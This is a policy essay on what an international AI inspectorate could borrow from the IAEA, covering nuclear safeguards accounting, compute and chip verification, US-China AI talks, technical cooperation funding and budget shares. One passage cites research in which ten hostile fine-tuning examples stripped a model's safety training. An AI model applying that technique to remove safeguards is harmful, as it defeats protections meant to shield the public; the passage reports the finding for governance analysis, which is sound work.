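# What a neutral international AI inspectorate should copy from the IAEA, and what it should avoid

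## What an AI inspectorate would do and how the IAEA is built

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna. Its inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, and its other departments help member states use nuclear technology in medicine, farming, energy and industry. An AI inspectorate would be a similar international body that checks whether states and companies keep the rules they have agreed on for advanced artificial intelligence. No such body exists, but since 2023 company heads, politicians and academics have proposed one, usually as "an IAEA for AI". Anyone who adopts that model will also face a dispute over the IAEA's neutrality, because several governments have accused it of serving some of its members against others.

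### How the IAEA works

The IAEA grew out of a December 1953 speech in which US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international body to hold nuclear material and put it to peaceful use. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957. Under Article II, the agency must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adopts these two aims for AI almost word for word. By Belfield's count, 178 of the 193 UN member states belonged to the IAEA in 2024.

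All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. Between its meetings, the Board of Governors oversees the work and approves inspection agreements. The Board has 35 member states, whose seats depend on region and nuclear capability. It appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, to lead the Secretariat, the international staff that includes the inspectors. The inspectors establish the facts, and the Board votes on whether a state has broken its inspection agreement, with governors voting as their governments instruct.

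Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Most of the agency's inspecting power comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear material to inspection. The five have only "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each chooses the civilian facilities that inspectors may see. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and items there. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives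 the agency more information and access to more places.

This arrangement puts the heaviest inspection on states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate could hardly copy it, because the most capable AI developers are in the United States and China. Inspectors would spend much of their time in the two member states best able to resist them.

At a declared facility the core of the work is bookkeeping. The operator measures its material and submits a Physical Inventory Listing, an itemized list of type, quantity, location and form. Inspectors count items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. For each accounting period they then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

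MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X what came in, Y what went out, and PE the measured stock at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 517 kg has an MUF of 3 kg, and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error can explain the gap. For plutonium, the agency treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The method works because plutonium cannot be copied, and any that has left one place must be somewhere else.

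Bookkeeping cannot reveal a plant that a state never declared. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA therefore compares what a state reports about itself and what inspectors collect with other information, including news reports, scientific articles, the agency's own databases and anything one government chooses to share about another. Roughly once a year, analysts use all of it to draw a conclusion about each state. Krawec credits this cross-checking, more than any single tool, with making the system work. Accused governments find the information supplied by other states easiest to attack, because it comes from a rival.

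When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach. If the Board formally finds that the state has not complied with its obligations, the Statute requires it to inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Comprehensive agreements also let the Board go to the Security Council without such a finding, if inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has happened. The Board can cut off IAEA assistance and the General Conference can suspend a member's privileges, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there. An AI inspectorate that used the same route would send its reports on American and Chinese conduct to a body in which the United States and China can each block action.

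### What AI inspectors would look at

Plans for an inspectorate mostly focus on data centres, training runs and finished models. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model for weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Belfield wrote in 2024 that regulators were settling on around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the level for extra scrutiny. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size needs 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 30,000 chips for a little over three months. Belfield expected runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to be possible by 2030, on tens of millions of chips drawing 5 gigawatts. An installation like that is difficult to hide from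 satellites, electricity suppliers or the few firms that make the chips.

Inspectors could start with hardware. Krawec outlines a "Hardware Inventory Report", the counterpart of the nuclear Physical Inventory Listing, in which a data centre's operator would list the centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The operator would send the report to the inspectorate in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations. Belfield would add unique identifiers for advanced chips, a registry of their owners, and random audits to catch smuggling or tampering.

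An inspector who knows where the chips are still does not know what they are computing. In 2026 War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, published a demanding test case in which the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set size without declaring it in advance and having it monitored. For policing such a rule, Belfield points to a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a more elaborate scheme, which would first require building special-purpose verification hardware to go inside data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre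 that can run checks on secret data without exposing it.

IAEA safeguards offer little guidance for model tests, in which testers set a model tasks to find out, for instance, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. National AI safety institutes already run such tests for their own governments, and Belfield wants models tested during training as well as after it. IAEA safeguards inspectors weigh and assay nuclear material. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe, and IAEA safety missions visit only by invitation. Two competent laboratories will agree on the mass of a plutonium sample to within a known error. The result of a model test depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried, so two competent teams can disagree about what a model can do, and a government that dislikes the result can blame the method.

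Krawec examined 24 tools used by the IAEA's safeguards department, looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware, and rated how feasible each counterpart would be on technical, institutional, political and timing grounds. Of the three she discusses at length, an AI version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System scores high. The IAEA's database collects news, government publications, company announcements, social media posts and journal articles by keyword, refreshes twice a day, and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. A research group could build an AI version without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting scores in the middle. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add incident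 reports and test results, but only if they chose to. Hardware inventories score low because someone would need the power to demand them.

By her ratings, the tools an inspectorate could use soonest rely on what others have chosen to publish, and it would need a treaty before it could use the tools that let it gather its own facts. This is awkward for an agency meant to be neutral, because in its early years it would depend on companies and governments for information much more than the IAEA does at a plant where it has seals on the doors.

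### Who has proposed what

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and others took up the idea that year. Belfield, who favours the idea, concedes that these early calls lacked a detailed plan.

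Later in 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of body, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's own regulator holds AI developers to the common standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. Other states would enforce the standard by refusing imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor firms and computing clusters directly and might send its own inspectors, although he describes the difference between the two approaches as a spectrum. The difference still matters for neutrality, because a certifier judges a government's diligence, while an inspector can at least start by counting machines.

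Belfield's agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. The benefit sharing would be modelled on the IAEA's technical cooperation, which mostly helps developing member states. The agency would grow in five steps. First, national institutes would test the leading models, and second, they would pool their methods. Third, governments would turn those methods into common standards at the international AI summits. Fourth, monitoring would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Fifth, there would be trial inspections of data centres. For enforcement, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without a certified regulatory regime could not import the most advanced chips.

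The plan draws on the IAEA's gradual start, when the agency's safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the inspectorate would begin with a network whose institutes, as Belfield lists them, belong to the United States, Britain, the EU and close partners such as Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia, but not China. The same paper also proposes a US-led project in which allies would build frontier AI together. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether an inspectorate with those origins would treat China and the United States impartially.

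American and Chinese experts have worked on narrower ideas. In September 2026 Reuters reported on papers from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times ran the report under the headline *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, but "safeguards" there does not have its IAEA meaning, and none of the proposals in the report includes inspectors. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

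On 24 November, twelve authors, several of them Chinese, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They ask how the two countries could turn aims for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

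### What the two governments had agreed by the end of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua's side of the Brookings exchange. In September, in Washington, they added a communication channel for AI incidents and set the next round of the dialogue for November. Two months later, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that it was unclear what counts as an incident or who would answer at each end. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do, that will be the closest the official talks come to an inspectorate's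 work.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a broader emphasis from Xi, who called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control. No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained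 how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Those channels allow talks but give nobody a right to inspect anything. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. For now, founders would be designing an inspectorate for an agreement that its two indispensable members have not made.

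### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think designing such an inspectorate is pointless. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a Russian news item on the idea's prospects, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy said that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely and that its verification would be technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, and how quickly a technology with both civilian and military uses spreads into other systems.

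Much of this is because software can be copied. Belfield answers that the trained model may be intangible, but frontier training needs enormous quantities of equipment from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a good reply about training, but it doesn't address well what happens afterwards. The inspectors' equation works for chips, since a chip that has left one data centre must be somewhere else. It doesn't work for weights, because a thief can take a complete copy and leave the original in place. Using a model also takes far less hardware than training it did. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds workable approaches for data centres, but severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices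 in areas such as weapons. Belfield also admits that his case weakens if developers learn to train across scattered sites or to reach the same ability with much less computing. An inspectorate could plausibly verify a rule on large training runs, but it could not certify that a country has no copy of a given model.

Private companies lead the field in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear programmes. This difference weakens the analogy less than it seems to, because utilities and fuel companies own many of the plants that the IAEA inspects today. The safeguards agreement binds the state, which must get its companies to keep records and admit inspectors. Belfield estimates that an AI regime would have to deal with only five to ten of the largest companies. Inspection would be harder when a company from one country trains a model on rented chips in another. Governments have started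 to regulate that too. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips abroad. But those are one country's export controls, and an inspectorate would need both the host state and the company's home state to answer its questions.

Expertise is a harder problem. To find a dangerous ability that a developer has missed or played down, a tester may need to know as much as the developer, and most people who know that much work for developers. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by checking only hardware and declared training runs, which requires skills similar to auditing, but then it would not assess what a model can do. It could also borrow testers from the national institutes, among which Belfield imagines a division of labour, with one concentrating on biological risks and another on the inner workings of models. The inspectorate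 would then depend on the testers' employers.

Belfield also answers critics who say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that testing will produce the evidence. Two years later, officials in both capitals name hacking, biological weapons and runaway AI agents as shared worries, but this has not led their governments to accept inspections. Other critics say the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it remarkably successful, but he cites only one review, which is thin support for a claim so important to the model. An agency can also be good at measuring plutonium and still lose the trust of the states it inspects.

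### Politicization, and a test for credibility

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, lists the balance of power between nations, along with verification, among the problems that designers of an AI agreement must solve. Failure to manage that balance is usually called politicization, but people use the word for three situations that call for different evidence.

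Actual bias means that someone skews a finding, an appointment or a spending decision to serve one state's interests. Proof could be a draft report that changed after an ambassador's call, or an inspection list that omits one country for no technical reason. Such proof seldom becomes public, because inspectorates work in confidence.

An agency is dependent when one member pays so much of its budget, employs so many of its staff or supplies so much of its intelligence that the member could cripple it if displeased. Dependence would make bias easy, whether or not any occurs. Unlike bias, it can be seen in budgets, contracts and staff lists, and founders can limit it before the first inspection.

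Perceived bias is the belief among members that the agency serves someone else. Even if false, the belief can do damage, because the accused state refuses inspections and its allies on the governing board vote with it. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage. An inspectorate would face both suspicions from the start. It could not dispel them by argument, but it could avoid the kind of dependence that would serve as evidence for them.

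The founders should judge every choice by whether a state that dislikes a finding would still have reason to believe it. The state doesn't have to say so publicly, since a government caught cheating will deny it however good the evidence is. A choice passes the test if neither the state's own engineers, reading the report in private, nor governments with no stake in the dispute would find grounds to doubt the finding.

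Suppose inspectors report that a Chinese data centre carried out a large training run without declaring it. If the evidence comes from American intelligence, China has a reason to disbelieve the report even if it is true, and so does any third country that remembers earlier intelligence that turned out to be wrong. The report is much harder to deny if the evidence comes from monitoring hardware that Chinese and American engineers examined together before anyone installed it. The same is true if the data centre is American and the intelligence is Chinese.

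The test is stricter for states with less power. A developing country without a frontier laboratory may have no satellites or intelligence service to check the inspectors' work. Yet under an arrangement like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, it could lose access to advanced chips because of an adverse finding about its regulator. It can judge that finding only by what it can see of the agency: who paid for the inspection, who employed the inspectors and where the information came from.

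## Deciding whether the inspectorate should also spread the technology

A state without a frontier AI laboratory would have little to inspect and would gain little from joining an inspectorate. The IAEA's founders faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s, when few countries had a reactor, and they responded by having one agency both promote nuclear technology and inspect its use. Founders of an AI inspectorate would have to decide early whether to copy this, because later arguments over money and posts depend on what the agency is for.

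### The bargain behind the Statute

Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed that countries receiving nuclear material from a new agency accept controls on its use in exchange. The agency's Statute lists help before control. Article II names the spread of benefits first and the bar on military use second. Article III then sets out what the agency may do, starting with assisting research, supplying materials and equipment, spreading information and training scientists. Safeguards come fifth, and they originally covered what the agency had supplied, plus whatever else states asked it to inspect.

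The NPT extended mandatory inspections to states the agency had never helped. In return, Article IV promised the treaty's parties the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Neither text specifies how much help a state should receive for accepting a given amount of inspection, so each side can claim that the other has not done its share.

Both texts can also be read selectively. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that usually speaks together with China, quotes the first sentence of Article II on its web page about the agency, *IAEA matters*, but omits the next one, on military purposes.

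### How a country gets help

A technical cooperation project starts with a government. In February 2026 the IAEA invited members to submit outlines, called Programme Notes, by 31 May for projects in 2028 and 2029. It advised each country to plan its new national projects around the sum it had received in the previous cycle. Under the agency's rules, the requesting government defines the nature, extent and scope of the help, and the G-77 and China (2025) want the Secretariat to state this principle in every future programme. Secretariat staff appraise the proposals and assemble them into a two-year programme. In November the Board's Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee reviews the programme and recommends it to the Board for final approval. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, speaking as a donor, counted over 450 new projects for 2026 and 2027.

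The recipient also pays a little. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi (2021) reminded members that a national project can begin only when the government has paid at least half of its "national participation costs". Argentina's full charge was about €97,000 in 2024. According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories that year, 36 of them among the least developed.

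Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. The General Conference approves a yearly target, and a scale of shares gives each member a suggested portion of it, but no member has to pay. The agency measures the result with a simple ratio:

rate of attainment = payments received ÷ target

For 2024 that was €91.2 million ÷ €96 million, or 95.0%. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) breaks this down by member. Of 177 members, 111 paid at least their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The United States and China, with shares of €24 million and €14.1 million, each paid 98.6%. Spain paid nothing that year, and its share of just under €2 million was equal to about two-fifths of the total shortfall. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with shares of around €10,000, each paid more than five times their share.

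The G-77 and China (2026) noted with approval in June that attainment for 2025 had reached 99.6%. But in November 2025 the group had complained that the year's rate was low, so much of the money seems to have arrived in the last weeks of the year. A payment that arrives in December is little help to a project manager who needs to order a radiotherapy machine in March.

A rate near 100% also means less than it appears to, because the members set the target. The target was €98 million for 2025 (G-77 and China, 2024) and stays the same for 2026 and 2027. The agency lists approved but unfunded projects separately, as "footnote a/" projects. These totaled €69.3 million for 2026 and €57.1 million for 2027. For 2026 the committee expected to recommend spending of up to €100.7 million, so about 41% of roughly €170 million in planned work had no funding.

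A donor can choose an unfunded project and pay for it with a further voluntary contribution on top of its share of the fund. In 2024 these extra contributions and gifts in kind made up a quarter of all resources for technical cooperation, up from 16% in 2015. The G-77 thanks the donors but says such money can never be a reliable source. For a neutral agency, the larger worry is that recipients will learn to please the donors who choose the projects.

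### What developing states mean by balance

Inspections are funded mainly by assessed contributions, which members are legally obliged to pay, while help for developing countries depends on a voluntary fund. This difference explains most of the G-77's long campaign for "balance" between what it calls the promotional and non-promotional activities. It wants funding for technical cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable", because the number of recipients has grown faster than the staff and funds that serve them. When the draft budget update for 2027 left out the adjustment for inflation, the G-77 and China (2026) called this a further cut of 3.8% a year, on top of a compromise that it already thought too low.

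In June 2026 the group told the Board that promoting and transferring nuclear technology is the agency's "main statutory function". This overstates the Statute, since Article II sets two aims and does not rank them. The group's financial grievance does not depend on that claim, because the agency ranks the two in practice by making funding compulsory for inspection and optional for technical help.

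Balance also requires keeping inspection separate from technical cooperation. The G-77 and China reject any condition on that cooperation, including a requirement that the recipient first improve its nuclear security. They objected to a "holistic or integrated" treatment of safety, security and safeguards in the design of new installations, especially small reactors, and by March 2026 the Secretariat had stopped using the phrase in its safety and security reports. A plant designed so that cameras and seals fit easily is cheaper to inspect. Engineers would probably have little objection to designing plants this way, but a government that wants its first reactor may see it as a new condition for getting one, set by countries that built their own reactors without having to meet it.

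Donor governments accept the principle, at least on paper. The Vienna Group of Ten, made up of mostly Western states, calls the three pillars of the NPT (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use) equally important. The two camps disagree about how much money donors should give and which conditions they may attach.

China has interests on both sides. It sides with the developing countries and has the second-largest share in the fund, and Hua Liu, a former Chinese official, runs the technical cooperation department. In an AI body, it could likewise campaign with developing states for wider access while its own companies were among the main subjects of inspection. This would affect how American negotiators viewed any benefit-sharing clause.

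### Does help bring states in and keep them?

For a country with no reactor, safeguards mean paperwork and visits with no visible benefit. The IAEA's help with cancer treatment and crop research gives the country's ministries a reason to defend membership, and gives its scientists some familiarity with the agency before any dispute begins. A government that pays five times its share presumably thinks it benefits.

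The evidence that technical help makes states more willing to accept inspections is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. Nobody can observe how the same states would have behaved without the help, and parties to the NPT have to accept inspections anyway, so technical cooperation cannot explain most of the access that inspectors have. It also does not stop a determined government from leaving. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA in 1994, and the IAEA still lists it in its accounts as a former member owing $39,712 in programme costs. The more likely benefit is political support, because states that receive help have a reason to care whether the agency survives, and many of them vote on its budget and leadership.

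### Three ways the double task can go wrong

An agency that wants the technology it regulates to spread may be too lenient with those who use it. The standard example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress charged in 1954 with both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that it had failed to apply the new environmental law properly to reactor licences. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Research and development went to an energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

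The IAEA is less like the commission than it seems, because its safeguards inspectors don't issue licences. The commission did, so every concession on safety brought a reactor closer to opening. The nuclear industry would also suffer badly if a state built a bomb out of a civilian plant, which gives an agency that promotes nuclear power some reason to inspect well. Still, one person has to both promote nuclear power and report on inspections in public. According to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026), Grossi opened the General Conference in September 2026 with estimates that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060. In his 2021 statement to the Board, he appealed for payments to the fund and then reported uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran.

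An AI inspectorate that tested models would be closer to the American commission than to the IAEA, because its verdict on whether a model is safe enough would affect how fast the model spreads. If members judged the inspectorate's head by how many countries had adopted AI with its help, the head would have a motive to hesitate before announcing that a widely used model was dangerous.

The second danger is that help passes on skills that a weapons programme can use. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on the IAEA's technical cooperation by country and year from the early 1970s to 2007. They separated help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the making and reprocessing of reactor fuel, from help in fields such as medicine and farming. After allowing for other likely causes in a statistical model, they found that states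 that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The result is a correlation, and the obvious alternative explanation is that governments already interested in a bomb ask for fuel-cycle help. Very few states have ever run a weapons programme, so a handful of cases can produce a result like this one. Several of those states also got far more help from foreign governments or black-market suppliers than from the IAEA. But even if the alternative explanation is right, the agency was helping some governments that were interested in a bomb. The finding is a reason to screen help by what it provides, but it isn't an argument against the cancer clinics.

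Finally, an inspectorate that provides technical help can also withdraw it. In 1981 the IAEA's General Conference suspended assistance to Israel after Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In December 2006 the UN Security Council restricted technical cooperation with Iran, mainly to humanitarian purposes such as food, farming, medicine and safety, and in March 2007 the IAEA's Board halted or limited 22 of the 55 projects in which Iran took part. The Board was at least following a Council order with a published list of permitted purposes, so outsiders could check whether the agency had cut the right projects.

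Iran's latest complaint is harder to check. In November 2026 IRIB News, run by Iran's state broadcaster, published the country's statement to the technical cooperation committee. Iran said that the agency had turned down experts it nominated for regional projects, that applicants for training courses could not complete their online registration, and that equipment bought for Iran under a regional project had gone undelivered for a long time. It also said that reference materials that normally arrive within a week had been pending for months. According to Iran, the agency justified this with Security Council resolutions that ended long ago. Britain, France and Germany hold that those resolutions came back into force in September 2025, while Iran, Russia and China deny it.

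These claims come from one aggrieved party. Iran also paid nothing towards its €342,720 share of the fund in 2024, although sanctions make it hard for Iran to move money abroad. Iran's statement cites the Statute's ban on political conditions but leaves out that the ban covers only conditions incompatible with the Statute. But if Iran's facts are right, officials withdrew help through a registration form and a delayed parcel, and no government had to vote for it. Iran asked what membership would then be worth. An agency that relies on help to keep its members should have an answer ready, and the best one would be a rule that any cut in help needs a recorded decision with reasons.

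### What an AI body could offer

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body, proposed a global fund for AI and a network of centres to build skills in countries that lack them. Belfield would have the inspectorate itself share the benefits of AI. Either approach could start with at least three kinds of help that would be useful almost immediately.

Computing time is the most obvious resource for an international body to share. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Vinicius Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing. Thirty of those countries offer the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world has 52. The paper also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters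 of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. An international body could buy computing time in bulk and allot it to universities and hospitals in other countries.

How much a fund the size of the IAEA's would help countries depends on whether they want to use AI models or train them. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI system, fell more than 280-fold in two years, so a small grant now pays for a lot of use. Most countries still cannot train a strong model, and a fund of this size would not change that.

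Safety testing may be the better form of help. A health ministry that plans to use a foreign model in its clinics cannot easily find out whether the model's safeguards work in local languages, or whether its medical advice suits local drugs and diseases. Few countries have an institute that could run these tests, but the inspectorate or a partner could run them on request. It could also train regulators and engineers, which costs little and would, over time, give a neutral agency more people to hire from.

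Sharing access to the strongest models is more delicate. A radiotherapy machine treats tumours and is of little use to a bomb-maker, so the IAEA can sort much of its help by subject, as Brown and Kaplow did. General-purpose models are harder to sort this way, because a system that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but that training is easy to undo. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The researchers did this both to a model with downloadable weights and to one available only as a paid service that let customers train it further.

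Gomes nevertheless argues that restriction alone makes matters worse, because users who cannot get a model through a supervised channel turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or copies on their own machines, where nobody can see what they do. He cites a network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025, after it had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. The case proves that people evade controls, but not that they would have used a supervised service if offered one, and a smuggler's customers may be exactly the people who would not. His more modest claim, that subsidized access in a monitored cloud would keep a larger share of ordinary use in view, is easier to accept.

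But monitoring also exposes the recipient, because whoever runs the cloud can see which ministries and laboratories use it and perhaps what they ask. If the inspectorate ran it, a developing country would be handing its research to the agency that might later report on it. If an American or Chinese company ran it, the country would still depend on a foreign supplier.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on a stronger inducement, since only certified states could import the most advanced chips. This reverses the IAEA's rule. The G-77 has spent decades resisting conditions on help, and this agreement would work entirely through one. Most of the countries it affected would also gain nothing new, since certification would only lift a restriction that others had imposed on them. I expect many of them would call it a cartel, and the charge would be hard to answer if the certifier had no developing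 countries among its governors.

### Three ways to build it

Under the nuclear bargain, states without the technology accepted inspection in return for help obtaining it. In AI, the states that most need inspecting already have the technology and would be the ones providing help. Helping developing countries would instead secure the cooperation of those that host data centres or lie on smuggling routes. It would also win the support of many others, whose acceptance makes a finding look like more than an accusation by a rival.

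Founders could put inspection and technical help in one body, with separate budgets and separate chiefs. Developing states would gain the most bargaining power, because they could refuse to pass an inspection budget until the money for help was secure. The United States and China could each use help to win support on the governing board, and could compete for senior posts outside the inspection department. By custom, a Russian heads the IAEA's nuclear energy department, and EUalive's *IAEA appointment of sanctioned Russian official fuels questions* describes the quarrel over Grossi's latest Russian appointment in November 2026. Even with two chiefs, the head of the whole body would still both grant favours and announce findings. The founders would also have to decide whether inspectors may read the files of the colleagues who deliver help. Those files could give early warning of a secret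 project, but governments that knew inspectors read them would treat trainers as spies.

The work could be split between two sister bodies, one to inspect and one to help states use the technology, on the model of the 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The inspectorate could then publish a finding against a state without controlling that state's computing grant, and the assistance body could keep working there unless its own members voted to stop. The two rival powers would have less to trade and fewer ways to pressure inspectors. Developing states would gain an organization whose head is responsible only for assistance, but they would lose their leverage over the inspection budget, and donors could underfund the assistance body once the inspectorate was running. A founding treaty could guard against that by requiring states to join both bodies and to fund both through the same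 compulsory scale of contributions.

An inspectorate that only did verification would be the quickest to set up and the easiest for the United States and China to accept. It could begin with those two countries and add the few others that host large numbers of AI chips. Developing states would get some protection from accidents and misuse, but nothing else. If exporters then made chip sales depend on the inspectorate's certificates, those states would bear the burden of a system in which they had little say.

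Of the three options, the sister bodies would give a state that dislikes a finding the most reason to believe it. They remove a motive for leniency and a means of punishment through a rule that outsiders can see. If the two powers will accept only verification at first, the treaty could still set a date and a funding formula for the second body, since a promise to negotiate help later would repeat the vagueness of the NPT's Article IV.

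Safety testing is hard to place under this design. It requires the same skills as inspection, and few people have them, so two teams would compete for recruits. But an agency that had told a health ministry a model was safe would be embarrassed to report a dangerous ability in it a year later. The helping body should therefore give and sign the safety advice, even if it has to use the inspectorate's published methods.

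## Deciding who pays

An inspectorate that only verifies would ask its largest members to pay every year for their own scrutiny. A member can withhold money when it dislikes the results, until inspectors cannot travel, or offer extra money to have them look harder at a rival. The IAEA is vulnerable to both kinds of pressure, and late payments brought it close to running out of cash in 2026.

### How the IAEA divides the bill

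*The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Members owe €439.0 million of this as assessed contributions, and interest covers nearly all of the rest.

To share out the dues, the agency starts from the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. That scale takes account of each country's national income, population and debt, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026), and it gives the United States 22% of the bill and China 20%. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows how the agency adapts these figures into its own "base rates". The largest payer's rate rises from 22% to 25%, and the 21 members at the UN's minimum stay at 0.001%. The agency multiplies every other rate by one coefficient,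 which brings the total to exactly 100%:

coefficient = (100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) ≈ 0.962

China's share falls from 20% to about 19.2%. A member at the minimum pays a little over €4,000 a year, while the United States owes about €110 million.

The dues pay for safeguards (€172.4 million in 2026) and for everything else (€266.6 million). Each member pays its base rate towards everything else. For safeguards, poorer members have long paid less, under an arrangement called shielding:

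safeguards dues = base rate × category percentage × safeguards budget

A country with a base rate of 0.1% owes €266,553 for the general part of the budget. Its full share of safeguards would be €172,420, but if it is in the last shielded category, it pays 88% of that, or about €151,730. This saves it about €20,700, less than 5% of its whole bill. The 32 "unshielded" members make up the difference by paying more than their base rates.

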